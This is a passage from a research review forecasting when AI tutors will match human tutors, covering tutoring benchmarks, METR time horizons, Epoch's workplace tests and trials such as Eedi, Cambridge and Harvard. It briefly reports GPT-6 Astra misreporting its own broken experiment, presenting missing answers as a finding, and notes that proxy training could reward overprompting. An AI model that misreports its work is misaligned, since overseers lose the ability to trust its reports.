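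Even a good fit would not give a date for human-level tutoring, because the 90% in the table is an arbitrary target and not a human score.

MRBench includes scores for human tutors, but its scores can't be compared over time because people marked the 2024 replies and a small model marked the 2026 ones. The comparison by Abdulsalam and Aroyehun also has experts and novices answering the same students as the models, but the models all date from about the same time. Repeating the comparison each year with new models and the same markers would give a trend.

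Third, the test items must not be in the models' training data. Srinivasa and colleagues have put a sample of TutorBench online, so later models may have been trained on some of it. A model that has memorized items scores higher without tutoring any better, and the curve then predicts an earlier date for matching human tutors.

A benchmark can no longer track progress once it is saturated, meaning that models score too close to the ceiling for it to separate them. Srinivasa and colleagues gave this as a reason for building a harder test, writing that GPT-4 had nearly perfect scores on earlier tutoring benchmarks, including MRBench. On MRBench, GPT-4 scored that high for spotting mistakes but not for making the next step clear. Because a benchmark can be saturated on one skill and leave much room for improvement on another, an average over all its skills is a poor basis for extrapolation.

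### Reasons to expect fast progress

General-purpose models tend to improve at most things together, so a forecaster could reasonably use a trend from areas with better data. Those trends are steep. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in six months of 2026, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. In the Remote Labor Index, AI agents attempt real freelance projects and people judge whether a paying client would accept the work. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the latest figure at 15.8%.

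AI progress may also be speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in November 2026 that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) pointed out.

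Doubling k halves the wait. In the illustrative example, the wait would fall from 2.1 years to about one. But the 2063 date would move only to the mid-2040s, because the slope would still be small.

The TutorBench scores fit this argument badly. Between June 2025 and March 2026, the best score from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic rose by one point, while their models got much better at mathematics and programming. But METR dates the acceleration from October 2025, and the newest Anthropic model on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, came out only a few months later, so the tutoring data leaves out most of the fast period. The flat scores are good evidence that teaching didn't keep up with those subjects through early 2026, but we can infer very little from them about the models released since.

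Models improve somewhat unevenly, even in the areas with the best data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 for software engineering, although its overall score is lower than Astra's. If a model's abilities can differ between two such heavily tested subjects, its tutoring ability can also differ from its other abilities.

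### Why teaching may improve more slowly

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works well when the check is quick and reliable and takes little compute. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that the method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

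Improvements in tutoring are especially slow to measure, because the test is whether a student can solve a similar problem a week later without help. Each measurement therefore takes a student and a week. It also takes many students to compare two tutors, because students differ from one another far more than tutors differ in their results. Suppose a new version of a tutor raises learning by 0.10 SD compared with the old one. By the usual statistical conventions (a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a trial would need about 1,570 students in each group to detect the improvement. A pretest that explained half of the variation among students would cut this to about 785. By contrast, that many attempts by a programming model can be checked in minutes.

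Developers can get around this, most obviously by training on a substitute. A model judge can mark millions of tutoring replies against a rubric, which makes the training signal as easy to get as it is in programming. If Muse Spark's twelve-point lead on TutorBench came from this kind of training, other developers could probably catch up within months. But Adak and colleagues warn that students might not learn any more from the resulting models.

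Another substitute is whether the student gets the next problem right in the same session, which a company with millions of users could record at almost no cost. This measure is misleading for the reason VanLehn gave about novice tutors, who can prompt so much that students make fewer errors but also learn less. Training a model to maximize correct answers within the session would reward it for prompting too much.

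Some of the weakness in current AI tutoring may come from the prompts rather than from training. When Ai2 tried a more detailed prompt, the models showed ability they evidently already had. A product team can write such a prompt in a week, so part of the gap could close faster than any trend in model scores suggests.

The training-signal argument fits the TutorBench scores, where models were better at checking a student's steps than at offering examples. METR found something similar outside teaching. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and to score philosophical arguments. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and the models scored the arguments less well than people did. The second result is relevant to essay marking, which also involves judging arguments that have no answer key.

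But the argument can't explain why developers differ so much. Srinivasa and colleagues found that Claude models were better than the others at giving hints but worse at explaining and assessing, although every company faces the same shortage of data on learning. Choices about what to train for seem to matter too. The argument is therefore much stronger for student learning than for scores on tutoring tests. Test scores could jump whenever a large developer decides to work on them, but progress on student learning would still require data from students, which takes time to collect.

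### Similar scores and different work

Even a reliable forecast of a model's general ability would not show how well it does a particular job. Epoch AI tested models on 11 realistic tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October. Graders marked each result against the standard for a human employee, and 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each.

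Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure because a manager would have rejected or returned every one of those results from an employee. The average also doesn't show which items the models missed. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Most of the experiment's steps may have been fine, but its conclusion was wrong.

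The second round, in November, is more useful for forecasting. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two are roughly tied on the index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

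The 17-point gap comes from only eleven tasks at one small research organization, so its exact size shouldn't be given much weight. Still, anyone using the index to predict performance at Epoch would have expected a tie. Tutoring is less like what the index measures than Epoch's research is, so predictions about tutoring could easily be further off.

The two rounds also show that a change can look sudden to an employer. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Scores can rise for years while people still have to check and repair everything, until the work is good enough that they can stop. That threshold is high for an AI tutor working alone with a child, because a ten-year-old can't correct a wrong explanation the way an editor can fix a cluttered graph.

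In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) argue that high scores on the Remote Labor Index and two similar tests would not mean that AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. TutorBench items are even more self-contained, since the model gives a single reply to a tidy account of the student's problem.

### METR's time horizon

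The best-known trend in AI forecasting tracks the length of tasks that models can complete rather than their test scores. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%.

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has the model try each task about eight times. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate, with the logarithm of the human time on the horizontal axis. One way to write the curve is p = 1 / (1 + (m/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, m is the human time in minutes, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 120 minutes and b is 1, the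 model succeeds on half of the two-hour tasks and 80% of the half-hour ones, so requiring 80% success instead of 50% cuts the horizon to a quarter of its length.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. Starting from 110 minutes, the horizon would reach a 40-hour work week in 31 months at the slower rate and 18 months at the faster one.

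The trend holds up fairly well to rechecking. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. With a seven-month doubling time, an error that large would shift a predicted date by only about eight months.

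How the horizon relates to actual work is much less settled. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of real research tasks the company's agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The success rate also depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing one kind of software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

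Forecasters can't assume that the seven-month doubling applies to tutoring. METR's original tasks were all in software and research. It also looked at other areas, such as self-driving and operating a computer, but its data for many of them was less robust, and teaching was not among the examples.

The length of a teaching task doesn't measure how hard it is. A good hint takes an expert twenty seconds, but choosing it may be the hardest part of the lesson, while making a worksheet can take an hour and be easy. The chance of success also depends on the student, since the same hint can work for one child and confuse the next, whereas software either passes its tests or doesn't. A 50% success rate is useful when a programmer can throw away the failures, but it would be awful in a tutor.

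The nearest equivalent would be how long a model can keep tutoring well. Models can already write a good single reply, but almost every combination of model and software failed the 30-day simulated course in EduClaw-Bench, so by that measure the horizon is probably between a few minutes and a month. Nobody has run human tutors through the same course or repeated the test on several generations of models, and extrapolating a trend would require both.

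### Dates for each teaching task

The available data support the following dates. All of them concern performance on a test (level 1).

| Teaching task | Human comparison | Date the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting and locating a mistake in math | Expert tutors in MRBench | 2024 |
| Guiding a student after a math mistake | Expert tutors in MRBench | 2024 for the guidance itself; about level by then on making the next step clear |
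| Choosing when to support and when to push | Trained volunteers and college students | August 2026, with a detailed prompt |
| Choosing when to support and when to push | Experienced teachers | None |
| Explanations, hints and feedback in the sciences | None | 2028 to 2063, or never, for 90% of TutorBench's criteria; none for human level |
| Marking essays | None | None |
| Planning lessons | None | None |
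| Tutoring one student for a month or more | None | None |
| Teaching a whole class | None | None |

The 2024 dates are the most reliable, but even they depend on scores from markers who may have given experts too little credit for holding back help. Each date also applies only to the best model on that skill. No single model in MRBench beat the experts on every skill, and a product has to use one model, or a few, for the whole conversation.

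For explanations and hints, the range of plausible dates is wider than the table shows. Working tutors might well score below 68.6% on TutorBench, in which case models have already matched them. They might also score above 90%, in which case the slower trends put a match decades away. Testing a few dozen tutors on a sample of the items would show which is closer to the truth, and would improve the forecast more than another year of model scores.

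Forecasts for the other tasks have to rely on judgment, and they are better given as probabilities for a specific piece of work than as a single date. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* does this for one researcher's duties. For moving a finished article from a Google document to two websites, it gives a 10% chance that AI can do the whole job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028. The task counts as done only if the researcher would want to use the result.

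Lesson planning could be the first of the tasks without an estimated date to get one. Northcutt and colleagues already have expert tutors comparing AI-written plans for the same student. If some of those experts also wrote plans, and the team repeated the blind comparison a year later with new models, they would have a human score to compare the models against and the start of a trend. Estimating a date for essay marking would take little more than a set of essays that several teachers have marked independently. A month of tutoring is far harder to test, because each result requires tutoring a real student for a month.

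## Trials that set AI tutors against human tutors and teachers

Few experiments have compared students who had an AI tutor with students who had a human one. The two that come closest to a fair comparison are both British. In one, experienced teachers checked each of the AI's messages before the student saw it. In the other, the AI worked without supervision, but for only 40 minutes.

### Supervised AI and expert tutors

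Hundreds of secondary schools use the math platform of the British company Eedi. The platform's questions are multiple choice, and each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception. In May and June 2025, 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools took part in a randomized trial during their usual weekly hour on the platform. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) describes what happened when a student got the first question of a unit wrong.

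The platform showed 91 of the students a prewritten hint about the misconception. The other 74 got a text chat, and each time the platform chose at random between two kinds. In one, a teacher tutored the student without AI help. In the other, Google's LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for tutoring, drafted each message, and a teacher approved, edited or replaced it. The same 17 qualified teachers handled both kinds of chat, which looked the same on the student's screen.

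| Correct answers after help (%) | Hint | Teacher alone | LearnLM with a teacher checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second try | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Any later question in the unit, including the second try | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

The last row is the most informative because students answered that question without help and it covered a new topic. The supervised AI was ahead by 5.5 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +12.4), and the researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it was truly better. The gap is roughly 0.11 SD, which would be respectable if it lasted, but the measure is a single multiple-choice question on the next topic.

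Eedi had hoped the AI would do almost as well as the teachers and was surprised that it did better. Eedi's *AI in education 7 five things I learned* gives a possible explanation from Bibi Groot, who co-led the study. LearnLM's instructions were to ask students about their reasoning, while the teachers tended to find the misconception and fix it as fast as they could. The teachers' approach fits what VanLehn found about human tutors, and they could presumably learn to ask about reasoning too. Three of the five teachers interviewed said they had picked up ideas from the drafts, and if they used these when tutoring alone, the measured gap is smaller than it would otherwise have been.

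Some of the gain may also have come from the extra time students spent in conversation. Groot told The 74, in an article that Black Enterprise republished as *AI Tutors, With A Little Human Help, Offer 'Reliable' Instruction, Study Finds* (2026), that students had longer conversations with the supervised AI than with a teacher alone.

### What the teachers changed

The teachers sent 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with one or two characters changed, usually to remove an emoji. They found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Stanford SCALE wrote in its *Research Notes* that these results suggest AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", but no student in the trial used LearnLM without a teacher reviewing its drafts.

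A 76% approval rate for single messages implies a lower rate for whole conversations. If a conversation has five drafts and the substantial edits fall at random, the chance that it needs none is 0.764 to the power of 5, or 26%, so about three-quarters of conversations would contain at least one message that a teacher had substantially edited. In practice the edits probably clustered in difficult conversations, so fewer conversations would be affected, but an unsupervised AI is also most likely to fail in the difficult ones.

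Teachers most often edited drafts to change the pace so that the student wouldn't get fed up. These changes made up 44% of edits and affected about one draft in nine. LearnLM would keep asking a child to explain an answer when the child had understood it and wanted to leave. One teacher said she overrode the AI because students quite often got frustrated and lost all interest in the question. Without her edits, some of those students might have closed the chat. Another fifth of the edits adjusted the tone, for instance to greet a student the teacher had helped before.

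It is also possible that the teachers were sometimes too easy on students and that LearnLM would have done better without them. The trial couldn't test this because it had no unsupervised group. It supports the claim that, on this platform, a teacher who checks an AI's messages tutors about as well as the same teacher working alone, and perhaps somewhat better.

That could still affect cost a lot. When asked for LearnLM's most useful feature, 82% of the teachers chose helping them support several students at once. The trial couldn't measure how many students each teacher could handle, because the teachers kept switching between the two jobs in the same lesson.

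Two features of the setting favored the AI. Eedi's questions had already identified the student's misconception, and the platform gave this to LearnLM along with an explanation of the correct answer. The teachers could only type. A teacher sitting beside the student can see a confused face or a half-finished calculation, and might well do better than 60.7%.

### AI working alone

Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan of the University of Cambridge tested an unsupervised AI tutor in *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (2026), published in the British Journal of Educational Technology in November. They recruited students aged 16 to 18 at one English sixth-form college, which teaches the last two years of school, and gave them math problems harder than any in their exams. They randomly assigned each student to get help from a human teacher, Khanmigo Lite (a simplified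 version of Khan Academy's tutor) or a search engine with its AI features switched off. Neither the teacher nor the AI was supposed to give students the answers.

There were eight questions in two sections, which got steadily harder, and students could decide how many to try, according to Ennion (2025), in *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*. Each section lasted 20 minutes. News Anyway's *AI maths tutor keeps sixth formers working harder* (2026) gives the main results for the 149 students:

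- Students with the human teacher attempted the most questions overall. Attempts rose slightly more between the two rounds in the AI group, by 0.4 of a question on average.
- By the end of the second round, the AI group said they were pushing themselves harder than the teacher's group did, and this difference was statistically significant.
- On a scale of one to five, the problems' perceived difficulty fell between rounds by 0.39 points with the teacher, 0.16 with the AI and 0.15 with web search.
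- Afterward, 5.8% of the teacher's group felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of the AI group and 32% of the search group.
- The kind of help made no significant difference to whether students then chose easier or harder problems. That depended on how much they liked a challenge to begin with.

The differences in stress look large but involve very few students. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's report of the study, *研究：AI辅导解数学难题与减压 效果不及真人教师*, mentions 154 usable questionnaires. The percentages fit 3 of 52 students being stressed with the teacher, 10 of 52 with the AI and 16 of 50 with web search. If the teacher and the AI were equally stressful, chance would produce a gap of seven or more students about 4% to 7% of the time, depending on which standard test one uses. This suggests that the AI was more stressful, but the evidence would have disappeared if a few students had answered differently.

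The 0.4 rise in attempts is even weaker evidence that students improved more with the AI. The rise is less than half a question, in a group of about 50, and students can attempt more questions without getting more right.

The headline of Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) goes further than these results do. Ennion's description of the design lists attempts, effort, difficulty and the choice of later problems as measures, but no test of what students had learned. Whether a student feels calm or struggles doesn't show how much they learn. Still, it isn't a good sign that Khanmigo Lite did no better than a search engine at making the problems feel easier. Ennion thinks teachers are better at judging how a student is responding to a challenge, as the Eedi teachers did when they changed the pace.

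The human result may depend heavily on one person, since Ennion writes that a grant paid for "a human teacher" to provide the support. An unusually reassuring teacher could have produced the low stress figure, which would then be weak evidence about teachers in general.

Outside schools, medical educators have compared AI with expert instructors in surgical simulators, where students practice operations on virtual patients. Fazlollahi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction*, found that 23 medical students who received AI feedback performed better than 24 who had an expert instructor. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training*, a later trial with 41 students in each of the two groups, found no significant difference. *Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction* pooled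 four studies with 268 participants. Experts rated the AI groups' technique slightly higher, though the reviewers had low certainty in that result, and the AI groups reported more unnecessary mental effort.

In the 2022 trial, 22 of the 23 students who had learned from the AI said they would prefer both AI and human teaching. Surgical simulators are a favorable setting for AI because the software can measure what the student's hands do. Good results there are only weak evidence that a chatbot can teach fractions.

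### A tutor against a class

*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared PS2 Pal, an AI tutor built for an introductory physics course at Harvard, with the course's classroom teaching. In fall 2023, 194 students covered surface tension one week and fluid flow the next, studying one topic at home with the AI tutor and the other in class. Experienced instructors taught the class using active learning, in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. Students learned significantly more with the AI tutor, in less time, and said they felt more engaged and motivated.

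The class was a strong comparison for the AI tutor. Miller told the Harvard Gazette that the result was "shocking" because the course was already very well taught (*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course*, 2024). Kestin and colleagues also designed the tutor around the same teaching principles as the class, so better lesson planning alone doesn't explain the tutor's better results.

Because the Harvard trial compared an AI tutor with a class, its result combines the benefit of individual attention with whatever AI adds or takes away. Separating the two would require a group with human tutors. An instructor has to choose one pace for the whole class, while a student with a tutor, human or AI, can go back over a difficult step or skip an easy one. Human tutors also beat classes, by a very large margin in Bloom's experiments. The AI group also worked at home, so the two groups differed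 in setting as well as teaching.

In 2023, college students learned more about two physics topics from a purpose-built AI tutor than from experienced instructors teaching a class. For forecasting, this is best counted as human-level performance under a narrow definition. The topics were as narrow as Bloom's, and the result is not evidence about a full semester or about younger students who are less likely to do the work at home.

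The researchers suggested using AI to introduce new material at home rather than to replace the class. This would leave class time for advanced problem-solving and group projects. A reviewer at the University of Virginia who has long advocated active learning reached a similar view in *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics*.

### AI advising human tutors

Tutor CoPilot gives suggestions to a human tutor, and the student never sees it. When a student makes a mistake, the tutor can click a button to get three possible replies, then edit one, ask for others or ignore them all. Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues tested it in *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) with 783 tutors at FEV Tutor, a company that tutors by online chat. Roughly half of the tutors had the tool for about seven weeks in spring 2024. The 1,013 students were in grades 3 to 6 in a southern US district, and all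 had scored below grade level the year before.

Students whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to pass the short test at the end of a session. The gain was 9 points for students of the tutors the company had rated lowest. Tutors with the tool asked more probing questions and gave less generic praise. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year.

Wang and colleagues had planned to measure scores on a standardized test at the end of the year, but they couldn't do this properly because students moved between tutors with and without the tool from one session to the next. They instead roughly estimated that a full year with the tool might raise scores by 0.024 standard deviations. That is tiny, but at $20 per tutor the tool may still be worth buying.

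This trial, by far the largest of the four, supports the claim that AI can improve human tutoring, which is separate from the claim that AI tutoring works. If anything, it suggests that parity will be harder to reach, because the human tutors an AI has to match may soon have AI help too. A forecast about "human tutors" in 2028 should therefore specify whether they can use AI.

### How old the AI was

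The AI in a trial is usually out of date by the time the trial is published. The AI ages below are counted from the end of each experiment, or for Cambridge from August 2025, when Ennion wrote that data collection was complete. These are minimum ages, because the models in these products were released earlier.

| Trial | AI tested | Published | Minimum age at publication | Minimum age in December 2026 |
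|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | PS2 Pal, as of fall 2023 | June 2025 | 17 months | 3 years |
| Tutor CoPilot | Tutor CoPilot, as of spring 2024 | October 2024 | 4 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Eedi | LearnLM (from Gemini 2.0 Flash), as of June 2025 | December 2025 | 5 months | 17 months |
| Cambridge | Khanmigo Lite, as of August 2025 or earlier | November 2026 | 15 months | 16 months |

Google first released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, so the model behind LearnLM was about a year old when the Eedi paper appeared. The paper recommends that anyone repeating the trial use Gemini 2.5 Pro. Journals add much of the delay between a model's release and a trial's publication. An early version of *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) went online more than a year before the final one.

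An old trial can easily understate what current AI can do. The Harvard and Tutor CoPilot trials preceded the large rise in OpenAI models' scores on TutorBench between GPT-4o and GPT-5. In *How Khan Academy Is Building a Better AI Tutor*, Khan Academy also reports a gain of six percentage points from its latest changes to Khanmigo. Those changes may well have come too late to benefit the Cambridge students.

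But a newer model won't necessarily lead to more learning. Better models make fewer mistakes, but LearnLM already made only five factual errors in 3,617 drafts. Teachers mostly corrected its pace and tone, and the flat TutorBench scores after GPT-5 give little reason to think that general progress alone will fix these. A better model also can't help a student who doesn't ask it anything. In a school trial of Khanmigo reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026), the median student messaged the tutor in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

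The age of the model is a good reason to be less certain about what a trial implies for current products, which could do better or worse than the one tested. It would therefore be a mistake to dismiss the Cambridge result because the AI was old, or to add a few points to the Eedi result for each new version of Gemini. The model's age is a stronger objection when the AI failed because it got the math wrong than when it failed because students got bored.

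### A trial that could establish parity

Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) registers a trial of 1,200 students at ten schools, planned for April to June 2026. Each student stays in one of four groups throughout: prewritten material, a human expert, supervised AI given only the current question, or supervised AI also given the student's history. The main outcome is a standardized math test from an outside company. This design fixes several weaknesses of the first trial, but teachers still check the AI's messages, and the public plan includes no later test to see whether the learning lasts.

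To show that AI tutors are as good as human ones, a trial would need five things.

In a trial of AI tutoring alone, an adult could keep order in the room and stop a chat in an emergency, but couldn't rewrite the AI's messages. Both the AI's students and the human tutors' students should have this kind of adult present. Otherwise the AI's students might do worse only because nobody was watching them.

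The human tutors in these trials should be the kind that schools hire, and they should work in their usual way, in person if that is normal, for the same number of minutes as the AI tutors.

A trial should last a full term, so that the novelty wears off and the tutor has time to learn about the student or become annoying. The analysis should count every student assigned to a tutor, including those who stop turning up.

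In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues report a math practice experiment in which AI help made the next attempt after a mistake more accurate. The evidence for gains on a delayed test without AI was only marginal.

Researchers have to set a margin, the largest difference they would still call equal, before they see any results. Otherwise a small trial can find "no significant difference" between almost any two tutors. The surgical trial had 41 students per group. Even if both groups had the same average score, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −0.43 to +0.43 SD, so the trial could miss a difference as large as the whole effect of a typical tutoring program.

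With a margin, the test works the other way around. To conclude that the AI is no worse than the tutors, the interval for the difference must lie entirely above minus the margin. To conclude that the two are equivalent, it must lie entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. A margin of 0.10 SD sounds strict, but large human tutoring programs achieve only about 0.16 SD, so an AI tutor with less than half of that effect could fall within it. A margin of 0.05 SD is more sensible. The number of students needed in each group is

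n = 2(1 − R²)(1.645 + z)² / d²

where d is the margin in SD and R² is the share of the variation in final scores that a pretest explains. The value of z is 0.842 for "no worse" and 1.282 for "equivalent". These values give a trial an 80% chance of success if the tutors really are equal, and at most a 5% chance of a false pass. With an R² of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Margin | Students per group to show "no worse" | Students per group to show "equivalent" |
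|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 620 | 860 |
| 0.05 SD | 2,470 | 3,430 |

Eedi's new trial has 225 students with human tutors and 375 in each AI group. Its 95% interval for the difference between AI and human tutoring will therefore extend roughly 0.1 SD either side of the estimate, so the trial could detect a large gap but probably couldn't establish parity to within 0.05 SD. In the first trial, which used a narrow measure, the bottom of the interval was −1.4 percentage points, or about −0.03 SD. Supervised LearnLM would have counted as "no worse" than human tutors if the researchers had set a margin of 0.05 SD beforehand.

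Human tutoring is the expensive part of such a trial. If 2,470 students each had three half-hour one-to-one sessions a week for 12 weeks, the tutors would have to work about 44,000 hours. Teaching students in groups of three would cut this to about 15,000 hours, but the AI would then only have to match tutors who were dividing their attention.

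## What AI tutors have done to learning in schools and universities

Researchers in several countries have tested what happens when schools add an AI tutor to their ordinary teaching, which comparisons between AI and human tutors don't show. The results range from a gain of 0.26 standard deviations to a loss of 0.37.

| Where | Students | What the comparison group had | Difference in results |
|---|---|---|---|
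| Sierra Leone, eight weeks | 1,763 in grades 7 and 8 | Usual math lessons | +0.26 SD |
| Nigeria, after school | More than 1,000 in secondary school | No AI program | More than +0.2 SD in English |
| Taiwan, five months | 770 in high school | The same AI tutor, with problems in a fixed order | +0.15 SD |
| Tennessee, two years | About 2,500 in grades 6 to 8 | Usual remedial math | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year |
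| Tennessee, practice experiment | 6,997 in grades 6 to 8 | The same software without AI | No overall gain a week later |
| Turkey, four sessions | About 1,000 in high school | Practice without AI | 17% lower with ChatGPT; no difference with an AI tutor |
| University of Maryland, one semester | 2,379 undergraduates | Courses without the AI assistant | −0.37 SD among sections of the same course |

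The Maryland result is for course grades and the others are for test scores, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the results vary too widely to describe AI tutors as having a single effect.

Even an AI tutor that writes excellent replies improves learning only if students have access to it, choose to use it, and think while they do. It also has to fit what their class is studying, and students have to remember the material when they no longer have the AI.

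### The overall pattern

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University, reviewed 52 studies that could separate the effect of AI from other influences, mostly by assigning people at random. Stanford's research collection gained 868 papers on AI in education in nine months, but only 32 qualified for the review. The other 20 studies came from an earlier round.

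AI usually improves the work students do with it, but its effect on what they can do afterward is much less predictable. Students who had AI write or solve things for them tended to learn less. When students used it to explain material or guide their own work, some studies found gains and others found no difference.

Tools built for education didn't reliably beat ordinary chatbots either. In one experiment with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the right answer and an explanation did better on the final test than those whose chatbot started with encouragement and hints. This result conflicts with many developers' view that a good tutor withholds the answer.

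The review can't show how AI tutors affect learning in American schools. Only five of its 42 studies of tools for students took place in American K–12 schools (kindergarten to grade 12), and they are an odd collection:

- One tested 58 high school students on neuroscience.
- Two examined Coursemojo, a reading and writing tool for sixth graders. Its users did better on state tests in Tennessee and Texas, but nobody had assigned them to it by chance, and the Texas users did no better on a second test.
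- One looked at how students' math practice changed after ChatGPT's release, which isn't a test of tutoring.
- The last was the Tennessee practice experiment, the only large randomized trial of the five.

The review stopped at June 2026, so it leaves out the two-year Tennessee trial and the Maryland trial. The two-year trial adds limited breadth because both Tennessee trials took place in the same county. The review also has little evidence on whether learning lasts. A few American studies found gains that lasted for three days to a week, which is much shorter than a school year.

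### Lessons with a teacher in charge

The largest gain came from Sierra Leone, where Google and its partner Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a Gemini setting that coaches students through a problem. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) gives the results from 12 schools. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a registry of economics experiments, lists 24 classrooms with the AI and 24 without.

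Teachers ran the lessons, and the researchers asked them to use Guided Learning in half of their math lessons for eight weeks, or 12 hours in total, according to *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026). Students worked in pairs toward goals the teacher had set, with prepared prompts and class discussions. Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* reports that the average student used the tool for 15 hours. Students very rarely use educational software more than researchers ask them to.

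Google equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, which implies that a typical year there adds 0.15 to 0.22 SD. American fifth graders gain up to about 0.40 SD a year, so for them the same effect would be roughly two-thirds of a year's progress. "Years of learning" is therefore a poor unit for comparing trials in different countries.

The result is also less certain because the researchers assigned 48 whole classrooms rather than individual students. If a tenth of the variation in scores was between classrooms, the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.05 to 0.46 SD, although adjusting for students' earlier scores would narrow it. About a fifth of the students had incomplete data. Google was testing its own product, but it registered the trial in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results later.

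The comparison classrooms had standard lessons, so pair work, prepared prompts and time on a computer may account for some of the gain. A third group with the same lesson plans and no chatbot would have helped separate their effects from the chatbot's. Students who were already stronger in math gained more, so the tool could widen gaps within a class even as it raises the average.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria that offered students AI lessons after school also had good results. *Little Impact of ChatGPT Availability on High School Student Test Score Performance* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, puts the effect on English at more than 0.2 standard deviations. Some of that effect may come from the extra hours of English the program added.

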